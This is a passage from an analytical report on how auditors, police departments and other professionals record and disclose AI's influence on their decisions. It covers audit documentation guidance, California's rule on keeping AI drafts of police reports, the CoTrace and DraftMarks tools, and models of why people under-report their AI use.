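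AS 1215 also requires something close to a before-and-after record. The file must include information that contradicts the final conclusion on a significant matter, disagreements within the team about such matters, and significant changes in the assessment of risk. The auditor should therefore record the earlier payments. If the assistant had warned her about them and she had overruled it, the warning would probably belong in the file too. The standard has no equally explicit requirement to record an AI suggestion that she followed, and if she changes her mind before writing anything down, the file will not show it. An inspector looking for undue influence would rather have a record of the suggestions she followed than of the warnings she overruled.

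The team must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report and keep it for seven years. After the 14 days, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds material must give a name, a date and a reason. This stops a firm from quietly changing a file before an inspection, but it doesn't preserve a chatbot exchange that was never added to the file. The US securities regulator separately requires auditors to keep correspondence and other communications. That rule arguably covers a conversation with a model that analyses the accounts, though its wording predates chatbots.

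### One set of documents for the tool, another for each audit

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has gone further in applying the test to AI. Its *AI in audit* (June 2025) separates what a firm should document once about a tool from what each audit team should put in its own file. The split applies to tools that perform audit procedures, such as assessing risk or gathering evidence.

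| | Kept once by the firm | Kept in the file of each audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Its purpose, the choice of model, how the firm developed and trained it | A short explanation, its purpose in this audit, and the version used |
| When to use it | The criteria for suitable use | The team's assessment against those criteria, including whether the input data was complete and accurate |
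| Why the firm trusts it | Governance, testing and approval | Evidence of approval, unless the firm has approved the tool for every audit |
| How people use it | Training, including ways to resist automation bias | The settings, the data or prompts entered, and how the team used the output |

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of its documentation can stay in the central record. A team that builds a tool for a single audit should put more in that audit's file. Describing a model's training in a thousand files would bury the few lines that differ between them. AS 1215 allows similar central records for matters such as staff training, provided that the audit file refers to them, but anything specific to one audit belongs in that audit's file.

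The guidance lists prompts only as material that "may be appropriate to document" in the audit file. Audit teams have even more freedom with outputs. They should explain how they used the output to reach a conclusion, but the guidance contains no instruction to keep all of it. If they ran the tool several times, they can decide whether to document every run or just the last.

That last choice could hide a lot. Suppose a tool flags a suspicious contract in 70 percent of runs and misses it in the other 30, and that the runs are independent. An auditor who would rather not find a problem could run it five times. The chance of at least one clean result is:

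1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent

If an auditor reruns an AI model until it finds no problems and documents only that last run, an inspector won't see the earlier results. The auditor may not be dishonest, since people often rerun a model because the first answer seemed odd. The software could log every run automatically, at almost no cost to the firm.

Auditors may not need to document tools that do not themselves perform an audit procedure. The FRC's examples include software that writes first drafts of working papers and chatbots that answer questions about the firm's methods. A team can leave these out of the audit file if an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the report without them. Yet these were the main uses of generative AI when the guidance came out. In the evidence the FRC gathered from the largest firms in 2024, generative AI was limited to assistants such as chatbots. In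 the United States, Going Concern's *The PCAOB Asked Big Firms How They're Using Generative AI* reports that some firms let staff use it for administrative documents and first drafts of memos.

The assistant that pointed to the liability cap might fall into this category if the firm regards it as a research chatbot. It could equally count as a tool for assessing risk, in which case the file would include the prompts and how the team used the output. The FRC acknowledges that the boundary is uncertain, and describes a language model that researches a company's business environment as "arguably" an audit tool. It suggests that a team can document less about the model if someone checks all its output against the cited sources. That check would confirm that the cap exists but would miss the earlier payments, because they were not in the model's output.

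### Three kinds of risk and what reviewers must check

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, deals with how these tools can damage an audit. It divides the risks into three kinds:

- The output is deficient. A model may invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself.
- The output is sound, but somebody misuses it, for example by treating a summary of lease clauses as a summary of the whole contract.
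- The firm's own methodology permits a use of the tool that does not meet auditing standards.

Undue influence can come from any of these, but the FRC describes it most directly under misuse. In one of its examples, an auditor takes a risk-assessment tool's output as the conclusion because she does not realise that the tool was only supposed to inform her judgement.

Firms can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, testing and approval before release, staff training and rules, and human review. These measures can partly substitute for each other. Lighter review may be enough for a tool that performs consistently well in tests, but heavier review may be appropriate when auditors write their own prompts, because central tests are then less informative about how the tool will behave. The FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output from a tool if using it leaves a lower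 overall risk of missing a misstatement than the alternatives would.

A human reviewer should check whether the output suits its intended use, is complete, accurate and internally consistent, and fits what she knows about the company. She needs the expertise to recognise a mistake. If a system carries out several steps by itself, a person may also have to inspect intermediate results or authorise the next step.

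Completeness is the hardest of these to check from the output alone. The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view for comparison, for instance by listing the risks of misstatement herself and then looking at the AI's list. That would work like sequential reading in radiology, except that the FRC doesn't tell her to write her list first or to keep it.

### The contract-review example

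In one of the March guidance's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm uses AI to choose which customer contracts to test when it audits a company's revenue. Here that example is applied to the warehouse company, with 300 storage contracts and scores invented for illustration.

1. The software splits each contract into numbered pieces, so that later steps can cite them.
2. A language model follows a prompt that specialists wrote in advance and extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some need no interpretation, such as a refund, a bonus or an unusually long term.
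3. Other terms require judgement, such as whether the company has promised one service or several. The model evaluates each with a separate prompt, and refers the question to the auditor if it is unsure.
4. A calculator adds up the scores. Say a refund clause scores 3, a bonus 3 and a long term 1, and the threshold is 5.
5. The auditor tests every contract above the threshold. She can see which terms led the tool to choose it.

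The tool selects a sample of 40 contracts. It leaves out one that runs for five years, pays the warehouse a bonus for low spoilage and lets the customer recover money if the temperature rises. That contract should score 7, but its refund is worded as "a credit against future storage", which the model does not classify as a refund. The contract therefore scores 4, too low for the sample. The model was not uncertain, so it did not refer the question to anyone.

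In the FRC's example, the auditor documents that she used an AI tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, what risk indicators they had, and how she tested them. The firm keeps the tool's prompts and test results separately. She has to check whether the overall result fits her understanding of the company, but not each contract's classification. An inspector could therefore follow all her work on the 40 selected contracts without learning that the tool had missed an important one. Rerunning the same version of the tool might reveal the omission, although a language model can give a different answer the second time.

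The firm trains its auditors to watch for signs that the contracts left out are riskier than they seem. In an example from the June guidance, a tool flags accounting entries because their values are unusual for their description. The team finds that the values are right, suspects the other entries with that description, and discovers that somebody had mislabelled them. The team succeeds because the tool also made a visible mistake by flagging correct entries, a hint the warehouse auditor doesn't get.

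She could instead test some of the 260 unselected contracts at random. Suppose the tool has wrongly left out 10 of them, and that she would recognise each one on reading it. If she picks 30, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (230/260 × 229/259 × … × 221/251) ≈ 71 percent

The file would then contain evidence about what the tool omitted, which a fuller description of the tool could not provide. This adds 30 contracts to the 40, so a firm might do it on only some of its audits and pool the results.

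The FRC's other example has a stronger safeguard: a tool summarises a company's board minutes, but the auditor still has to read them herself. She records that she used AI to focus her review and how the output affected her further work and conclusions. This is a good task-level record of influence if she fills it in honestly. She may still read the minutes less attentively where the summary contains nothing notable, and the file won't show how carefully she read them.

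### Guidance without binding force

Neither document is binding. The June guidance describes itself as "not prescriptive", and inspectors can assess firms only against the auditing and quality-management standards. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* describes the March document as an attempt to codify good practice, and says the firm and the partner in charge remain fully responsible for audit quality. A firm would not break a rule merely by keeping no prompts, but it would if an experienced auditor could not follow the work without them.

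The profession's complaints are mostly about what the March guidance leaves out. In *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the UK accountants' body ICAEW, Daniel Clark welcomes the three categories of risk but is disappointed that the guidance gives automation bias only one paragraph. This is slightly unfair, since the term comes up in several places, but the FRC mostly tells firms to train people about it, which is little help to a reviewer facing a fluent and confident answer. Clark also wanted advice on dealing with vendors, because most AI in auditing arrives as a new feature in software firms already use.

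Ian Pay, who leads ICAEW's work on data analytics and technology, points out that small firms lack the teams of technology and methodology specialists that the guidance assumes. The problem is worse for documentation, because a small firm that buys its software may be unable to find out how the vendor developed it. In that case, the June guidance suggests relying on independent assurance. Some readers also found the text dense.

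The FRC worries that too much paperwork takes time away from better uses. That is a fair concern about descriptions of models, which few inspectors will read. It applies much less to logs that software produces automatically, or to one sentence on whether the AI changed the auditor's mind.

### The PCAOB still relies on its general standards

The PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, and its project on data and technology is still at the research stage, according to Fieldguide, which sells audit software. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard-Setting Priorities for the First Time* confirms that this project covers AI. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (November 2025) reported that board member Christina Ho thought the PCAOB had fallen behind on AI and wanted principles on matters including documentation.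 Dozens of letters to the board the following spring put AI near the top of the agenda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

Meanwhile, the general standards apply. Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing for CalCPA, a California accountants' society, explains that recent PCAOB amendments require auditors to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information they obtain or process with technology. The amendments do not address AI specifically. Firms assume the standards permit AI if they validate it properly, but the PCAOB has not confirmed this.

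Private-company audits in the United States follow the standards of the American Institute of CPAs, which include an experienced-auditor test. Gadzhieva considers a note that "AI tool was used" insufficient under that test. This seems right, and it would rule out attribution only at the tool level in an audit file. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the institute issued a practice aid in October 2026 covering both companies' and auditors' use of AI.

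Inspectors could still set stricter expectations in practice. Gadzhieva writes that PCAOB inspectors have already criticised firms for using AI to find unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated it or dealt with false alarms. She does not identify the inspection reports, so it is hard to know how common this is. She also mentions a board member's fear that inspectors will demand so much information about the model that defending the use of AI will cost more than defending manual sampling. DataSnipper, another software vendor, says UK inspections have not yet caught up with the AI used on audits.

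### Do firms know what AI does to their audits?

Even a complete file would cover only one audit, so a firm would have to compare many to find out whether auditors defer too much to a tool. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor their automated tools. None of them formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. They mainly tracked how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences.

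The firms supplied this evidence in 2024, and most of the tools were ordinary data analytics, so the finding may not describe their practice with AI today. The firms told the FRC they intended to improve their monitoring. But KPMG's response suggests that attitude is part of the problem. In Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025), Emily Jefferis, KPMG's head of audit quality, called the effect on audit quality "a subjective matter". She added that KPMG carefully monitors adoption and aims to give AI to every auditor for every audit.

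Adoption figures show how many auditors use the tool, but not how often they follow it when it is wrong. A firm could measure some of this effect as in radiology, by recording how auditors rank a company's risks before and after they see the AI's ranking. It could also run the tool on old audits of companies that later had to correct their accounts, and count how many of the known errors it finds. Firms have a reason to count the mistakes that come to light, because many never will: an audit has no equivalent of a biopsy to confirm what the auditor concluded.

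### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025 the Australian employment department published an assurance review it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the rules and computer system that penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

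Deloitte corrected the report, and the department published the new version in October. In it, Deloitte disclosed that the work had involved a tool, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that the department itself had licensed and hosted. Deloitte did not say that the tool had caused the errors. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and both Deloitte and the department said the recommendations were unaffected.

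ISA 230 did not govern the file because this was not an audit of financial statements. But the department relied on Deloitte's judgement much as an investor relies on an auditor's. How much an earlier disclosure would have helped depends on its level. The statements in this table are hypothetical because Deloitte has not publicly explained how the false references arose.

| Level | Possible statement in the July report | What the department could have done |
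|---|---|---|
| Tool | "We used a tool based on GPT-4o." | Very little, since it had supplied the tool |
| Task | "We used it to find sources and draft the legal background." | Looked up the references and quotations before publishing |
| Passage | Marks on the AI-generated references and quotation | Checked those first |
| Prompt | The full exchange | Also checked whether the model had proposed any findings |

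The October disclosure named the tool, but by then that was the least useful detail. A task-level statement in July would have been enough to prompt a check, but only if it described the right task. If Deloitte had disclosed using AI only to analyse the computer system, the department would have had no reason to suspect the footnotes.

A good file would have been better than any of these disclosures at exposing the invented quotation. AS 1215 requires auditors to keep copies or extracts of the significant contracts they inspect. If Deloitte had applied the same rule to its sources, someone would have had to file the page of the judgment containing the quotation, and would have found no such page. Those copies would not have settled whether the model influenced the recommendations. To test Deloitte's assurance on that point, the department would need the exchanges with the tool and any conclusions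 the consultants had reached before using it.

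## Kept drafts and conversation logs

Software can store the text an AI system produced, or the whole conversation that led to it, and these records are more direct evidence of the AI's contribution than a disclosure. California now requires police departments to keep the first AI draft of a report. Researchers have built CoTrace, a program that estimates from a conversation how much the person and the model each shaped the result.

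### California's rule for police reports

A police officer is accountable for her report, and prosecutors and judges rely on it when they decide whether to charge or detain someone. Several companies now sell software that drafts these reports. Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, by default in the first person.

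California Penal Code section 13663, created by SB 524 and in force since January 2026, requires an AI-assisted report to name every AI program used and to state prominently: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which recordings went into the report.

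The law therefore combines tool-level disclosure, certification and a record. The disclosure alone would reveal as little as other tool-level disclosures, but it is more useful with the record, because a defence lawyer who reads it learns that there is a draft to request. The California Legislature (2025) lists the California Public Defenders Association as the source of the bill.

A standard notice also lets a department find its AI-assisted reports. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation requested such reports in 2025, the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, searched for the notice's wording and found more than 3,000 reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that they could not produce a list.

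Supervisors apparently can't identify AI-drafted police reports by reading them. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes a study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues in which 92 experienced supervisors assessed 80 reports without knowing that officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One. The supervisors rated those 20 as less accurate on average, but did no better than chance at identifying them.

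### What the first draft shows a defence lawyer

Suppose an officer questions a man about a stolen bicycle. While she describes what a witness saw, he says "yeah" several times, perhaps only to show that he is listening. EFF worried that software might report such a "yeah" as a confession. Suppose the man's lawyer obtains the first draft and compares it with the final report.

| The AI's first draft | The officer's final report | What the lawyer can infer |
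|---|---|---|
| "He said 'yeah' as I spoke." | "He admitted taking the bicycle." | The officer made the evidence stronger |
| "He admitted taking the bicycle." | The same sentence | The officer accepted wording that the recording may not support |
| "He admitted taking the bicycle." | "He said 'yeah' as I spoke." | The officer corrected the draft, so she probably read it carefully |
| Nothing about how he behaved | "He backed away when he saw me." | The officer added this, and the video may confirm or contradict it |

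The notice and the signature would be the same in all four cases. The lawyer could discover the doubtful admission by listening to the recording, but the draft shows him which minutes to listen to first and what to ask the officer. If she kept the AI's wording, he can ask whether she replayed the conversation before she signed, to find out whether the AI's influence was undue. If she strengthened the wording herself, the AI is not to blame, which is probably worse for the prosecution.

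Under section 13663, the draft does not count as the officer's statement. This is reasonable, since she didn't write it, but a prosecutor might argue that the draft is therefore exempt from the usual duty to hand over witnesses' statements. The section requires the agency to keep the draft but does not require it to give the draft to the defence, so lawyers will have to request it and courts will have to settle disputes.

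### Why it mattered that earlier products kept no draft

When EFF investigated Draft One in July 2025, the software did not save its drafts. An officer pasted the text into her report, and the draft disappeared when she closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors.

Without the draft, a lawyer could not distinguish the four cases in the table. EFF also warned that an officer whose testimony contradicted her report could blame the AI for the contradictory part, and that this would be hard to disprove. Another Axon employee argued that officers who use word processors don't save every version either. The comparison is weak because every version of a typed report comes from the same witness, whereas the AI draft is a second account of the event.

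Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme for learning from officers' edits, in which a language model compares Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submit and summarises the changes, with personal details removed. Officers' additions can include physical evidence, witness statements and details of the charges. A police department that wanted to check how carefully its officers reviewed their drafts had no saved drafts to compare with the submitted reports.

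Axon's *Draft One User Guide* announced a setting, planned for December 2025, that keeps the original draft, and attributed it to new legislation. The setting is off by default. SmarterArticles reports that no law in Wyoming requires police to keep AI drafts, so a department there can leave it off. A second setting deletes each draft when the department deletes the recordings it was based on. A California department that keeps its reports longer than its footage would break the law by using this second setting, and the guide advises such departments against it.

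### What the first draft leaves out

The officer can also contribute to the AI's first draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software can read the transcript and suggest details for her to add before it writes anything. She types or speaks her answers, and the software includes them in the draft. Axon doesn't store these answers, although it logs whether she gave any. If the draft says that the man "admitted" the theft, his lawyer can't tell whether the model misread "yeah" or the officer told it that he had confessed. The suggestions could also affect her memory, as the chatbot's question about the temperature log affected the warehouse manager's.

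The law also doesn't require agencies to keep the versions between the first draft and the final report. According to the California Legislature's summary, an earlier form of the bill would have required them to keep every draft. Suppose the officer's sergeant reads an intermediate version and tells her to make the admission sound firmer. The lawyer would see the change but wouldn't know that the sergeant had suggested it.

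Axon offers departments two other safeguards. One requires officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of a draft's words before submitting it. The other inserts absurd errors that officers must remove, such as a mention of a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Neither is a good test of whether the officer examined the draft. Moved words count as changes, so an officer can meet the first requirement partly by rearranging sentences. An officer who only skims the draft will notice the squirrels but may miss that "said yeah" has become "admitted".

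### How CoTrace scores a conversation

A first draft records what the AI wrote, not how the conversation led there. For that, an overseer needs the conversation itself, and a long one is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues built CoTrace, the program behind their finding that chatbots often influence what users ask for next. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies the goals of the conversation, such as a finished letter, and splits each message into small actions, such as asking or suggesting. It labels each action as *shaping* a goal, *executing* it, or neither.
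2. The model lists the requirements for each goal. A requirement is a condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "the letter fits on one page". The model tracks who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It labels the influence of each action on each requirement. Influence is *direct* if the action created or changed the requirement, and scores 4 or 5. It is *indirect* if the action only prompted someone else to create the requirement, and scores 1 to 3. An unrelated action scores 0.
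4. The program adds up the scores for each participant.

In words, the formula for the last step is:

a participant's shaping of a requirement = the sum of the influence scores of that participant's shaping actions

The program then adds these sums across all the requirements for a goal.

Suppose the grants officer asks the fund's assistant for the main weaknesses of the museum's application. It replies that the county archive has already scanned the plates. She asks it for a refusal letter of at most one page that gives this duplication as the reason. The assistant writes the letter and adds that it must also state the deadline for an appeal. Leaving out weaker links, CoTrace might score the conversation like this:

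| Requirement for the letter | Officer | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It fits on one page | 5 | 0 |
| It gives the duplication as the reason | 5 | 3 |
| It states the appeal deadline | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The assistant's share of the shaping is 8 ÷ 18, or about 44 percent. This number is not very informative because the formula doesn't account for importance, and the appeal deadline adds more to the share than the ground for refusal does. An overseer should look instead at the second row, which shows that the officer demanded this reason after the assistant had suggested it.

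The result also depends on how the model labels the assistant's first reply. The officer had asked for weaknesses, so the model might classify the reply as executing her request rather than shaping the goal. The assistant's shaping would then fall to 5 points out of 15, or 33 percent.

### What CoTrace found

Kim and colleagues ran CoTrace on 638 real conversations from five chatbot services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The chatbots supplied 11 to 26 percent of the shaping, depending on the task, and nearly all of the execution. They seldom set the overall goal but created many of the detailed requirements, from about 33 percent in academic writing to 47 percent in data analysis.

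Small requirements can matter a great deal in an accountable decision. If an officer sets the goal of ranking applications by public benefit, and the model adds that projects overlapping with existing collections should lose points, that added requirement could decide the museum's case.

The wording of a request also affects how much the model decides. In simulated conversations where a model also played the user, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31 to 70 percent when the user gave vague instructions. An inspector with many logs could therefore start with vague requests such as "Is this application any good?", which leave most of the criteria to the model. The exact percentages may not apply to current systems, since many of the real conversations involved older models such as GPT-4o.

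In a separate study, ten people each planned a trip with a chatbot and rated both sides' contributions on a 5-point scale, before and after they saw CoTrace's analysis. The paper's summary reports that their perceived contributions shifted by nearly 2 points. The largest shift was a drop of 1.8 points in how much of the execution they credited to themselves, which does not show that they had mistaken the AI's ideas for their own.

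Their ratings of their own shaping changed by 1 point on average, some up and some down, and the average rating rose by 0.2 points. Their ratings of the chatbot's shaping fell slightly. So the analysis changed people's minds, but it did not show that they had generally underestimated the AI's ideas. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have adopted the numbers on the screen.

### How far an overseer can trust the scores

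A language model labels the influence. One of the researchers checked samples of its output and judged 92 to 97 percent of the items correct, depending on the step. Most of its errors in labelling influence credited the wrong participant, which is the worst kind of error for attribution.

The choice of model also affects the results. The original model traced 37 percent of the requirements to the assistant, while a much smaller one traced 77 percent. The findings held up well when the researchers added random errors, but such errors partly cancel out, whereas a model that consistently credits one side would bias every score.

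CoTrace also misses most of the user's thinking. One participant complained that it gave no credit for the mental work of choosing between the chatbot's options. In an accountable decision, choosing and checking may be the most important things the human does.

CoTrace infers influence from the dialogue and doesn't test what would have happened without the AI. The log would look the same whether or not the officer already knew about the archive's scans when she asked for weaknesses. Only a before-and-after record, like those in radiology, would show the difference.

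A log may also leave open whether the AI use was acceptable. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review how two students had worked with a chatbot on an assignment. The reviewers identified broadly similar patterns of use, but one gave a student a 0 and the other left that student's score at 100. The fund would have to decide in advance what its officers may leave to the AI assistant, or its inspectors would disagree in the same way.

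### Showing the traces to a reader

Another approach is to show a text's history within the text itself. *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2026) presents a reading tool that does this with marks borrowed from paper. Masking tape covers AI-generated passages, and several layers mean the writer asked repeatedly. Smudges show where AI changed the tone. Clicking on eraser crumbs reveals the writer's prompt.

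In a test of DraftMarks, 70 people read a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT and answered seven questions. Half used DraftMarks. The others saw the AI-generated sentences highlighted and the chat log beside the essay, a combination of passage-level and prompt-level disclosure. The DraftMarks group answered an average of 4.29 questions correctly, compared with 2.86 for the other group.

DraftMarks had some advantage, because several questions were about the kinds of changes its marks display. The other group's low score matters more for disclosure rules, because those readers had the full conversation and still misunderstood much of what had happened. They also rated themselves 5.2 out of 7 on having enough information to assess the writing process, nearly as high as the DraftMarks group's 5.7. A rule that required authors only to attach their prompts could therefore make readers feel well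 informed without helping them much.

DraftMarks treats typed text as human-written and text pasted from another program as AI-generated. It would therefore mislabel a writer's own notes if she pasted them in, or a chatbot's sentence if she retyped it.

### Cost, privacy and privilege

Text is cheap to store, and CoTrace uses only about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) to process each conversation. Having people read the logs is much more expensive. If an inspector spent twenty minutes on each log, 5,000 decisions would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Inspectors would have to read a sample, or use a program such as CoTrace to choose which logs to read.

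Logs also contain private material. A police transcript may include a victim's medical history or a bystander's address. Section 13663 bars vendors from selling this information or using it for their own purposes, but lets them access it to improve their systems' accuracy. Axon's guide tells officers to treat their notes as "an informal memo for your eyes only". Keeping the notes would help a defence lawyer, but officers might write less, or more defensively, if they knew a lawyer could read them.

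Being watched can also change how people use AI. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plotania* that visible attribution made people who wrote stories with AI more aware of its contribution, but it also made them anxious about their identity and led them to use AI less. In an office, this may be harmless if staff just use AI less, but not if they switch to a chatbot that the office doesn't log.

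Work-product protection, which covered Archie Morgan's use of AI in his suit against V2X, can keep some logs from opponents. A law firm could still review its own lawyers' logs, because the protection is against the other side. There is less reason to protect a police officer's draft, because she is a witness rather than a lawyer preparing a case. Discovery in the humanities case showed that government staff who cancel grants can't count on such protection either.

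This gives institutions a reason to keep as little as possible, much as Axon's product manager explained. Few will keep logs that could embarrass them in court unless a rule requires it.

### What logs can show that statements cannot

Even a mandatory log covers only the system that produces it. Section 13663 applies to software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. Read literally, it doesn't cover an officer who types her notes into a general chatbot. It may also not cover Draft One when she gives it only typed notes, which the software allows.

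A log can also be misleading when someone uses AI outside it. Suppose the grants officer gets the point about the county archive from a chatbot on her phone, then types it into the fund's assistant as a requirement for the letter. CoTrace would give her 5 points for the reason and the assistant none. A log can therefore show that an AI system supplied an idea, but not that the officer came up with it herself.

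Within those limits, a log can show facts that a statement leaves to the writer's memory and honesty, such as the order of events. In Judge Padilla's case, a dated log of the ChatGPT exchange and a dated draft of the ruling would have been better evidence of that order than the finished judgment. A log also preserves output that the person left out of the final document, such as the chatbot's other suggestions for the blood-pressure trial.

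A log is most useful when the decision-maker is sincere but wrong. By trial, the officer in the bicycle case may firmly remember a confession. If the first draft contained "admitted" and the recording contains only "yeah", the defence lawyer can show the court that the officer's memory may have come from the draft.

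## Why people leave AI out of their disclosures

People leave AI out of their disclosures for at least three reasons. Some expect to lose work or respect if they admit using it. Others no longer know which ideas came from a model, like an officer who firmly remembers a confession that may have come from her software. Others used AI built into ordinary software and didn't think to declare it. These causes need different remedies. A heavier penalty may deter people from hiding their AI use, but it can't help those who have forgotten it.

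### When silence is cheaper

The simplest account of deliberate silence compares two costs. A person discloses if

cost of disclosing < chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose the cheesemaker's expert witness, a food scientist, gave a chatbot the warehouse's temperature readings, and it proposed what became her central opinion, that the cheese was still sound when the alarm went off. She expects to lose £500 of future work if she tells the court she used a chatbot, and £4,000 if she says it proposed her opinion. If the warehouse's lawyers discover that she concealed this, she expects to lose £20,000, but she puts the chance at 5 percent, so silence costs her £1,000 on average.

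If the court asks only which tools she used, she names the chatbot, because £500 is less than £1,000. If the court asks what the chatbot contributed, a full answer costs £4,000 and is worth giving only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. She could also answer vaguely, such as "I used a chatbot for background research."

| Her answer when the court asks what the chatbot contributed | Certain cost | Chance of exposure | Average total cost |
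|---|---|---|---|
| Full | £4,000 | None | £4,000 |
| Vague, and nobody follows it up | £500 | 2% | £900 |
| Vague, and it prompts questions | £500 | 10% | £2,500 |
| Silence | None | 5% | £1,000 |

The vague answer is easiest for her if she thinks nobody will follow it up. But if she expects questions, silence is easiest, and the court learns less than it would have by asking the cruder question about tools.

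These sums are invented, but some evidence suggests that more detailed disclosures do more harm to the people who make them. In an experiment on news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust scores and subscription rates, while one-line disclosures lowered neither. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version, so an editor who surveyed readers about what they want would not learn that detail reduces trust and subscriptions.

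People also tend to be least likely to be caught hiding the AI contributions that are most damaging to admit, since detectors miss ideas that people have put into their own words. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, argues, without data, that the pressure to under-report grows with the importance of the work, because a disclosure is permanent and brings stigma before anyone knows whether the work will matter.

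Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, give a fuller version of the model for platforms such as YouTube. In it, a creator who has used AI discloses when

v(1 − f) ≤ β[v(1 − fk) + p]

Here v is the value of the work, and f is the fraction of that value viewers still see in it once it carries an AI label. The platform detects concealed AI use with probability β and then imposes a penalty p, and viewers mark the work down by a further factor k for the concealment. The left side is the value lost to the label, and the right side is the expected loss from concealment.

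Wu and colleagues use β = 0.6 and k = 0.8 in their illustrations. With those values and v = 1, a creator whose viewers still see 90 percent of the value loses 0.10 by disclosing and expects to lose 0.17 by concealing, so she discloses even without a penalty. If her viewers see only half the value, she loses 0.50 by disclosing and expects to lose 0.36 by concealing, so she conceals unless the penalty is at least 0.23. Creators therefore disclose AI use voluntarily when their audiences mind it least.

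The model assumes detection is right more than half the time, which is optimistic for ideas. With a detection rate of 10 percent, the penalty for the second creator would have to be 4.4 times the value of her work.

In this model, higher penalties also lead some creators with sceptical audiences to give up AI instead of disclosing it. Once AI work is valuable enough, the platform maximises its income from viewers by imposing no penalty at all. A court does not have this reason to tolerate concealment.

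### How much trust a disclosure costs

The best-known evidence is *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which found in all thirteen of its experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that he or she used AI. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), which also reports that students' trust fell by 16 percent when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18 percent when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed it fell by 20 percent.

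In the grading experiment, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI less than one who had used a teaching assistant, and less than one who said nothing, according to notes on the paper by an academic, Glessmer (2025). Delegating the work was evidently not the whole problem. Disclosure still reduced trust when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output, and it did not matter whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

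Exposure by a third party reduced trust more than disclosure did, but this is a weak reason to disclose when exposure is unlikely. Even if exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, anyone who put the chance of exposure below one half would expect to lose less trust by staying silent.

Some of the distrust is reasonable. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, found that people see a discloser as less typical in how she works, less committed to her job and less authentic. The first perception is mostly a matter of convention and will probably weaken as AI use becomes ordinary. The last includes doubt about whether the work reflects the person's own judgement, which an overseer of an accountable decision ought to question. But people who use AI without disclosing it avoid this doubt.

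Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, measured judgements of competence and motivation instead of trust. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, AI users expected others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and others did. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier poster by the same researchers, shows that observers rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had other help or none. It also describes a hiring task in which participants had a financial stake in choosing well. Those who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often, which suggests that the penalty affects decisions as well as opinions and depends on who is judging. Schilke and Reimann likewise found that the penalty was smaller, though still present, among people with favourable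 attitudes to technology.

There is less evidence about doctors, and it is less direct. Glessmer quotes a study by Shekar and colleagues (2025) in which people rated medical answers with different labels. They trusted answers more when the label named a doctor, but the label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly increase trust. The participants were judging text, and a patient whose own doctor admits that software changed the diagnosis may react differently.

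In a related case, *The Disclosure Dilemma* reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. Disclosing AI use at the start made the message less credible and reduced the information readers retained by 17 percent, but the institution behind it kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards trusted the source much less. Those who received no disclosure did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages. A health agency therefore has a short-term reason to say nothing about AI, although its long-term reputation is a reason to disclose it.

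### Why honest users lose to silent ones

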